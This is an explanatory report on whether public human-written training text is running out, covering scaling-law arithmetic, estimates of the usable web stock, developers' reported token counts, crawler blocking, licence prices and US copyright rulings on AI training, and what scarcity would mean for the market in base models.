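# Is training text running out, and what would scarcity do to the market for base AI models?

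## Pretraining, base models and the question of scarce text

Large language models, which run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Much of their ability comes from a first stage of training on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and developers have improved each generation partly by using more of it. The supply is limited, though, and in *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. If they are right, the shortage will matter both to the companies that do this first stage of training and to the many others that build products on the resulting models.

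### From raw text to a working model

Training starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word each. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how training adjusts them. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, then changes the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step across the whole collection of training text. One complete pass is called an epoch, and the whole stage is called pretraining.

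Training reduces a model's loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on the fourth word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word after the first three, and the loss on a whole text is the average over all its tokens. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3, so a lower loss means better prediction. In base 2, the loss is the number of bits a computer needs, on average, to store each token with the model's help, which is why Greene treats prediction and compression as one task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out two weaknesses of loss as a yardstick. It covers only pretraining, and it can't be compared directly between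 models that cut text into different tokens.

Pretraining produces a base model. *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026) describes the traditional view that this model contains a broad range of human knowledge, acquired by learning to predict much of the internet's text. A base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks. Developers train it to do so afterwards, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token prediction to worked examples of good answers, and then using reinforcement learning (RL).

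In RL, the model attempts a task without being given the answer, and an automatic grader checks the result. The task might be solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes separate workloads for a generator, which produces the attempts, and a trainer, which then adjusts the model's parameters based on the grades. Generation took most of the time and energy. RL needs a supply of gradable tasks. Developers package these with a simulated workplace and a grader as RL environments, and increasingly buy them.

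*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, plus two short follow-up stages on selected material and on long documents, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Fine-tuning and RL took about nine more days. At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $2.75 million, excluding the research that developed the training method. The team published everything, including the training text, and calls such a model "fully open". The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so that others can run the model and train it further, but may keep the training text private.

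Olmo 3 also shows that training stages have become less distinct. Its second stage already included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the base model for RL.

How much of a finished model's ability comes from its base is disputed. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, however, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on a single base, GPT-4o, and for 18 months drew its gains from later training alone. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model get at it. Both accounts can be true, because a base may well hold more than the first attempts at post-training bring out. But a company that buys its base from somebody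 else needs to know how long later training can keep improving the same base.

### Two rules of thumb

Two approximations tie together text, model size and cost, and most forecasts of a shortage rest on them.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and engineers give the size of a training run as its total number of FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how many a run needs. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change costs about twice that, another 4. Hence

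**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The count omits a part of the work that grows with the length of the passages. That part was small for the 1,024-token passages Kaplan and colleagues used; for models trained on much longer ones the formula gives something nearer a floor.

With C fixed, a developer has to trade model size against the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues thought a tenfold increase in computing should go mostly into size, with a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Had they been right, few people would be worrying about the supply of text today. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and found instead that size and text should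 grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which overstated the loss of shorter runs. They then tested their prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computing as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

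Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual definition of compute-optimal training. At that ratio, a model with N parameters trains on D = 20N tokens and uses C = 120N² of compute, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute. A training run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is rough. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale and extrapolated the rest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted their results under three ways of counting parameters and got about 20 each time. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which used newer collections of web text, found 10 to 12. At a ratio of 11, a run with a given compute budget needs about a quarter less text, so demand would be lower but would still rise as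 budgets grow. A more serious limitation here is that all the 2022 runs covered less than one epoch, so they measured the value of fresh text but not what happens when a developer has to repeat it.

In practice developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because they pay for training once but pay to run the model every time somebody uses it. Running it takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a company with many customers prefers a smaller model trained on more text, even if its loss is somewhat higher for the same training budget. This practice is called overtraining. To overtrain tenfold (200 tokens per parameter) on a fixed budget, a developer shrinks the model by a factor of about 3.2 and increases the text by the same factor. Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, has about that ratio. Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of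 revenues and costs and found that, depending on how demand responds to quality, overtraining by as much as a hundredfold could maximise profit, which would take ten times the compute-optimal amount of text.

A change in model design has also increased the need for text. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks, so only a small share of its parameters is active for that token. The 6 in the first rule then multiplies the active parameters, as *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters shifts. For a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an optimum of 1.7 billion parameters and 9.7 billion tokens for an ordinary model. For a model with 16 experts, the optimum is 810 million active parameters and 20.7 billion tokens, which is about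 twice as much text before any overtraining.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) are recent examples. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | FLOP by the 6ND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
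| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 172 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 12 billion | 120 billion | 25 trillion | 2,083 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,462 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 673 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

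DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text, more than twenty times as many as Chinchilla. That is only 21 tokens for each of its total parameters, so whether it counts as overtrained depends on whether one divides by total or active parameters. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reported training a model that activates at most 16 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens, about one in eight of which came from material that combines text and images.

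### Four meanings of "data bottleneck"

People who say that AI faces a data bottleneck may mean any of four claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

One claim, made by Villalobos and colleagues, is that developers will use up the public stock of good human text. Testing it requires an estimate of the stock and a record of how fast training sets grow.

Another concerns access. The text exists, but developers cannot get it legally or at an acceptable price. Villalobos and colleagues left private messages out of their estimate because using them would raise legal problems and because they are scattered across platforms owned by competing companies. The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, is more hopeful and expects laboratories to license private collections on a large scale. This disagreement is about law and money, so it cannot be settled by measuring how much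 text exists.

Then there are diminishing returns: more text of the same kind stops helping much. Some of this is certain already. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss with the formula

**L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

in which E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable, and the other terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The last term shrinks ever more slowly. On the 2020 figures, when text is the only limit, each doubling of it lowers the loss by about 6%. So the real dispute is over how soon the next doubling ceases to be worth its price. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) records that Meta's models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were still improving at 15 trillion tokens, by a steady amount for each multiplication of the text. Sheer quantity can mislead here, though. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek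 threw out machine translations of poor quality and the output of weaker models, on the ground that such text mostly rewords what the collection already holds and may do harm over a long run.

The remaining claim is that nobody wrote the needed material down. How an experienced claims adjuster decides which files look odd, or how a particular firm closes its books, may exist only as habit. Willdepue calls this the "dark matter of the internet" and observes that models tend to do badly on subjects the web covers thinly. Neither more ordinary web text nor a method that learned more from each page would fix that.

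The most common mistake in arguments about scarcity is to treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. A court ruling that closes a newspaper's archive to developers reduces their access to text but not the amount of text that exists. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. This is good evidence that pretraining still improves models, but it doesn't show how much unused text remains.

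### The AI substrate market

A base model is expensive to make and cheap to copy, so it makes sense to sell it or give it away for others to build on. The AI substrate market is the market for base models, and for access to them, that other companies use to build their own models and products. Access can mean downloading the parameters of an open-weight model, or paying the owner to run or adapt a model that stays on the owner's computers.

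Pretraining labs, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and NVIDIA, train large base models from scratch. An RL specialist takes a base model, often another firm's, and uses reinforcement learning to improve it for one line of work. Data suppliers sell to both; Mercor, Surge and Scale AI are among the better known. One speaker, in a talk published by the industry conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), reported that a lab typically deals with 20 to 30 such vendors because it doubts that any one of them can maintain quality as volume grows. Buyers are the businesses and individuals who pay for the finished model or for work done with it.

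A developer who starts with somebody else's model can need far less training text. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens and then published. The further training used about 712 million tokens, including text from Welsh legislation and the proceedings of the Welsh parliament. That is roughly one token for every 35,000 in the original run.

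These roles overlap. OpenAI pretrains models, does its own RL and sells the result. For V4, DeepSeek used fine-tuning and RL to train separate experts in mathematics, coding and other fields from its base model, then merged them into one model. It therefore did in-house the work that an outside RL specialist would do. A specialist can compete only in areas the pretraining lab has not already covered, or where the specialist has a grader, a customer or a set of records that the lab lacks.

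The first remaining question is whether scarcity of text, in any of the four senses, limits training at the scale developers now use. If it does, the second is who still pretrains. The order matters because a fall in the number of labs that pretrain would not by itself show that text had run short. Labs may stop for other reasons, above all the price of chips.

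## Estimates of how much text exists

Nobody keeps a catalogue of the world's text, so forecasters use samples to estimate how much there is. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much public text exists and how much of it is worth training on. They also projected how much text the largest training runs will use each year.

### Counting web pages

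They began with the indexed web, the pages a search engine can find, and used Google's index as a stand-in for it. They estimated the size of the index with a method from an earlier study. If a word appears on one of every thousand pages in a representative sample, and Google reports 200 million results for it, the index should contain about 200 billion pages. They did this with 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate depends partly on the source of Google's count, since its interface for programmers reported about twice as many results as its search page.

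The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 1,750 tokens a page, or about 440 trillion tokens for 250 billion pages. The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, probably because it comes from a simulation over the whole range of each input instead of from multiplying the middle values. The 95% interval is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because of uncertainty about the number of pages.

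This estimate assumes that Common Crawl resembles the rest of the web, but it may not. About 45% of its pages are in English, while one observatory of online languages puts the English share of web content at 20%. If the observatory is right, the web could be more than twice as large as the estimate.

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the amount of text from how much people write. They estimated that 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text were uploaded to the internet in 2024. Scaling that to the number of users in each earlier year and adding up the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens. Because this total includes text behind logins, it is only an upper bound for the indexed web. Common Crawl alone contains about 130 trillion tokens, which is a lower bound.

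The stock of text seems to grow slowly. Google's index has stayed roughly the same size for a decade, perhaps because dead pages cancel out new ones or because Google limits what it keeps. One estimate puts growth at 0% to 10% a year. Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

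### How much of the text is usable

Much of the web is poor training material, and the estimate of how much is usable rests on thinner evidence. Villalobos and colleagues relied on a few filtering experiments, including one in which discarding 90% of a raw crawl gave the best results. They concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse.

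Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for repetition, because a developer can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) had estimated that repeated passes could make a collection worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Getting near 15 would take many passes and waste a lot of computing, so Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5.

The middle values give about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text (a fifth of 510 trillion), and using that text three or four times gives 300 to 400 trillion. The published estimate of this effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Roughly two thirds of the published figure is repetition, so it is not an estimate of how much good text no model has seen.

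The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, provides a check on the filtering step by giving token counts for each stage. Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. The English pages among these held 111 trillion tokens (Reflection processed non-English pages separately). Removing near-copies brought that down to 52.7 trillion, rule-based filters to 19.5 trillion, and trained quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion.

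So 18% of the text left after removing near-copies survived, which is close to the middle of the 10% to 40% range. Only 9% of the full 111 trillion survived. The difference matters because Villalobos and colleagues applied their percentage to the whole indexed web. If near-copies are as common there as in Reflection's crawl, the web holds about 45 trillion tokens of distinct usable text instead of 100 trillion. Reflection also repeated its training text only 1.7 times on average. At that rate, the effective stock would be under 80 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the published figure.

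That is probably too pessimistic as a limit for the largest developers. Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and at that size Reflection could be selective about its text. Its tests suggest that a larger run would justify a lower quality threshold. When the team sorted its English web text into twenty tiers by quality, the smallest test models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six, and the team kept nine for the final model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest a reason. Large models may have enough spare capacity to benefit from mediocre text, whereas a developer that filters strictly has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times.

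Better tools also recover text that older filters discarded. Reflection calculated that one widely used set of rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text in its final collection, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a classifier trained to find pages with rare factual knowledge among those of medium or low quality. The usable stock therefore depends on who is filtering and how large a model they plan to train, so a count of web pages can at best estimate it to within a factor of several.

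### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

For demand, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One extended the historical trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0), and by 2024 the largest had around 10 trillion tokens. The other started from a forecast of computing power. Putting the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter into C = 6ND gives

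**D = √(20 × C / 6)**

so a forecast of C, the computation in the largest run, turns directly into a forecast of D, the text it needs. On the combined projection, the median year in which one run uses the entire stock is 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 80% interval is 2026 to 2032.

The interval is narrow even though the stock is uncertain by a factor of ten, because demand grows exponentially. At 2.4-fold a year, demand doubles in under ten months, so a web with twice as much usable text would delay the crossing by less than ten months.

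An earlier version, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave a much earlier date. It predicted that high-quality text would run out in about 2024, with 90% intervals ending in 2025, and that low-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050. The demand forecast was about right, but the supply estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text was too low. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

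The 2022 estimate of ten trillion was based on the assumption that good text was an even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers, and curated material is scarce. Penedo and colleagues (2023) then found that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform those trained on curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that developers can repeat text without much harm raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these changes bring the estimate to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

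These two research findings moved the date by four years, though the amount of text in the world had barely changed. Another finding could move it again, in either direction, as the Beam figures show. The authors never treated the date as the end of progress. In a 2022 poll, Epoch AI staff gave about a 20% chance that lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040, and in 2024 the authors thought developers would likely find ways around the shortage.

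### How much text a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs

The median date assumes compute-optimal training, but developers usually overtrain, which increases the demand for text. At r tokens per parameter, a run of C FLOP uses D = √(r × C / 6) tokens. The table below applies this formula to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the last column shows the compute needed to use all 300 trillion tokens.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Text needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of 300 trillion | Run that uses 300 trillion |
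|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 6% | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 200 | 289 billion | 58 trillion | 19% | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2,000 | 91 billion | 183 trillion | 61% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The same amount of computation can use a sixteenth of the stock or well over half of it, depending on the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Each tenfold rise in that ratio cuts the computation needed to use up the stock by a factor of ten. According to Epoch AI, the computation in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. This agrees with the published projections, in which fivefold overtraining brings the date the stock runs out forward to 2027 and hundredfold overtraining to 2025. A developer's choice of ratio can therefore move the date by about three years, about as much as a tenfold error in the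 estimate of the stock would.

It is not clear which row describes the best current models. Patel and Han write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, but they do not name the models or give measurements. Among open-weight models, the Pro version of *DeepSeek-V4* is a rough reference point, with 673 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 106 trillion tokens, though the ratio is high partly because of the model's mixture-of-experts design rather than overtraining.

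### What developers report using

Most developers of open-weight models publish their training totals, which can be used to test the forecast directly. Their reports include NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), which describe models trained with particular attention to Korean. Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B* summarises the training of a model from the American company Arcee.

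| Model | Training tokens | What else is known about the text |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large (Neurohive) | 17 trillion | Models wrote or rewrote more than 8 trillion |
| *GLM-5* | 28.5 trillion | 28% more distinct code than the previous version |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | Includes synthetic web text |
| Solar Open 2 (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*) | 10 trillion | Selected from a pool of 20 trillion |
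| *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | About 70% comes from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections |
| Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | 23.8 trillion | 13.7 trillion distinct tokens |

DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens to train V4-Pro and 45 trillion to train the later V4.1-Flash. Small models can also use a lot of text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 11.2 trillion tokens over the pretraining stages of SmolLM3, a small open model from 2025.

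Extending the historical trend in the 2024 forecast from 10 trillion tokens gives about 58 trillion for the largest runs of 2026, or between 35 and 91 trillion using the interval for the growth rate. V4.1-Flash falls in the lower part of that range and every model in the table falls below it. From Llama 3 to V4.1-Flash, the total tripled in a little under two and a half years, or about 1.6-fold growth a year. At that pace, the largest open-weight runs would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2030, later than the median forecast but within its interval. Epoch AI also estimates much faster growth, 3.7-fold a year, for language datasets in general. At that rate, runs would have grown from 10 trillion to 137 trillion tokens in two years, but none of these open-weight developers reports a run that large.

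The totals also overstate how much human text the models were trained on. Reflection trained on its code an average of 2.3 times and on its scientific and technical text 2.1 times. Nearly half of Trinity Large's training data was synthetic. The size of a token also varies, and Motif's tokenizer can fit several words into one. Its developers calculate that the same text would exceed 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers they compared. Adding the totals together would not show how much of the stock is gone, because Motif and NVIDIA trained largely on the same text, and neither's use left less for the other.

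After allowing for all this, open-weight developers still seem to have more text to train on. Beam's 13.7 trillion distinct tokens are about a seventh of the 100 trillion implied by the 2024 estimate, and about a third of the lower figure, 45 trillion. The true fractions are smaller, because Beam's text includes source-code files and documents that a count of web pages would miss. But new material arrives slowly. When NVIDIA refreshed its collection of public code for Nemotron 3 Ultra, it gained 173 billion tokens, less than 1% of the model's training tokens.

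The evidence is much weaker for closed models. OpenAI and Google did not report the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues had to infer it from outside estimates of training compute. Using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an assumed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, they calculated about 13 trillion tokens. This method requires knowing the ratio, which closed developers tend to keep private, along with the number of epochs and the share of synthetic text.

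Public information does not show whether closed developers have already reached the limit of available text or used only a small part of it. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that compute went to pretraining, the run would have needed 41 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, 129 trillion at ten times that ratio and 408 trillion at a hundred times. The last figure is more than the whole effective stock.

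### What the count leaves out

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens covers public text written by people. Private text may be several times as plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens, then divided by Facebook's share of web traffic to get 3,000 trillion for all closed platforms. The method is rough, since starting from Reddit instead gives 140 trillion. Averaging the results from four platforms gave them 760 trillion. Messaging apps may hold another 1,000 trillion. Adding all this private text would delay the point when training uses all available text by only about a year and a half, and Villalobos and colleagues thought social media posts were probably much worse training material than web pages.

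Images and video are harder to convert into tokens. The paper counted an image, or a second of video, as 30 tokens of text, a compromise between estimates that range from three to several hundred. This gave 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. The video figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, so ten years at 30 tokens a second should come to 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. Correcting this would roughly triple the total for video. However, 30 tokens a second was meant as a generous upper value, and the total doesn't measure how much a language model could learn from video that it couldn't learn from text.

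Synthetic text has no natural limit. OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which approaches the amount of good text in Common Crawl.

A count also gives every token that passes the filter the same weight. The ten-thousandth banana bread recipe adds as much to the total as the only surviving manual for a rare machine, if they are the same length, though a model would learn far more from the manual. A worldwide total also doesn't show differences between languages, and it includes pages that developers may have no legal right to copy.

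Models could still improve after developers had used the full stock of text, because developers could make them larger. Using the Chinchilla loss formula and a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. These gains would require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing and allow another three to six years of slowing progress before a plateau.

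## Access to text: blocking, licences and lawsuits

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes news sites, forums and other pages whose owners may not want developers to copy their text. Since 2023, many owners have started to refuse permission or ask for money, and US courts are beginning to decide when developers may copy text without permission.

### Websites that turn crawlers away

Developers collect web text with crawlers, which are programs that visit pages and copy them. A site owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers should stay away and which pages they should avoid. The file has no legal force and can't block a crawler, though the major search engines obey it.

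*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked how website owners' instructions changed across 14,000 domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open collections of text drawn from Common Crawl. The study came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data. One sample was the 3,950 or so domains that supply the most tokens, and the other was 10,000 domains picked at random from those in all three collections. The team used an internet archive to recover each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one major AI developer or web archive from the whole site.

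The share of tokens in the three collections that came from sites blocking AI crawlers rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, names that site owners could use to refuse AI training specifically. Terms of service restricted more of the text, with 45% to 55% of all tokens coming from sites whose terms limited its use, but most crawlers ignore such terms.

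In the 2024 forecast, losing 7% of the stock would bring forward the date when demand catches up with supply by only about a month, because demand is growing so fast. Blocking has a larger effect on the mix of text. News sites in the sample of large domains had closed off nearly 45% of their tokens, so a developer who obeys robots.txt gets less journalism and relatively more company websites and online shops. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that misinformation sites are less likely than reputable news sites to have rules against AI crawlers.

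The totals also overstate what any single developer lost. Among C4's largest domains, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta.

More recent studies count sites instead of tokens, so their figures can't extend this series. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites blocked GPTBot completely, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. The spread of blocking may have slowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites research that found a surge in blocking followed by slower growth, and a small but growing number of sites that invite AI crawlers in. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026), which has data up to September 2026, reports that rules admitting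 GPTBot tripled in a year. Site owners still blocked training crawlers more often than crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question.

Many website owners who forbid a crawler don't block it. HasData, a web-scraping company, found that 47.1% of the sites that disallowed GPTBot served it the page anyway. Another 22.2% refused the request, and 10.9% returned the standard web code for "payment required".

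That code comes largely from Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for nearly a fifth of the internet and can block crawlers on its customers' behalf. Cloudflare announced in *Content Independence Day* (2025) that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. A year later it set new terms, under which it would keep training crawlers off any page with advertisements from 15 September 2026 unless the owner opted in (The Next Web, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline*, 2026). Charging crawlers is at an earlier stage than blocking them. Lorica's *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (2026) describes a closed trial in which a site can quote a crawler a price.

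### What licences cost

Few licence prices are public. *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌* (Liu and Duan, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese business paper Yicai, gives the two best-known ones. Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years, or over $50 million a year. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay *The New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. These contracts cover new material as it appears, and the parties have not published token counts, so a price per token can't be reliably calculated.

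Deals have multiplied since, with Cloudflare counting more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI companies in a single year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That figure isn't a count of training licences, because owners have begun to sell different uses separately. Lorica gives the example of an academic publisher that lets AI research products look up passages in selected books but doesn't allow training on them.

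### Books, bought and pirated

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to language models, and both ruled that training on books was fair use in the case before them.

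In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that a model that learns from books to write new text has a very different purpose from the books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed about the purpose, but he ruled for Meta mainly because the writers who sued offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that each decision depended on its own evidence, so a plaintiff with a stronger case could still win.

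Anthropic had obtained its books in two ways, and Alsup judged these separately from the training. It had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. He held that this was fair use because each scan replaced a copy the company had paid for and Anthropic did not give the scans to anyone else. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library. Those downloads took the place of purchases, and in his view a later lawful use could not excuse them.

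Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The company paid for the way it had acquired the books, since Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. It is therefore misleading to call the settlement a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, as Mills (2026) does in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*.

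The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. A book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens, so Anthropic paid about 2.4 cents a token. If it had bought the same book for $20, the text would have cost 1/150 as much, not counting scanning. If other courts follow Alsup, any lab can get printed books for little more than the cover price, without negotiating with a publisher. But books are a small source, since a million of them that long would supply 125 billion tokens, about 2% of what the Allen Institute used to pretrain Olmo 3.

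### The ROSS ruling

The first appeals court to rule on AI training took a stricter view, in a case about a different sort of product. Ross Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by contractors. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The contractors based the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by its editors.

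On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that copyright protected 2,243 of these headnotes and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Ross argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which served only to train the system. But the judges focused on the purpose of the training, which was to build a product that would help lawyers find relevant law, as Westlaw's headnotes did, and would replace Westlaw. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million public court opinions. Using the headnotes was quicker, but the court said that ease did not justify copying.

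The court distinguished the case from generative AI. Ross's system only returned passages from existing opinions, and the judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that the case also differs from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because headnotes involve relatively little creativity and Ross competed more directly with the owner of the text. A chatbot trained on a thousand novels is a less obvious substitute for any one of them.

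Rights holders still see an opportunity in the courts. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, makes their case in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the ruling's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

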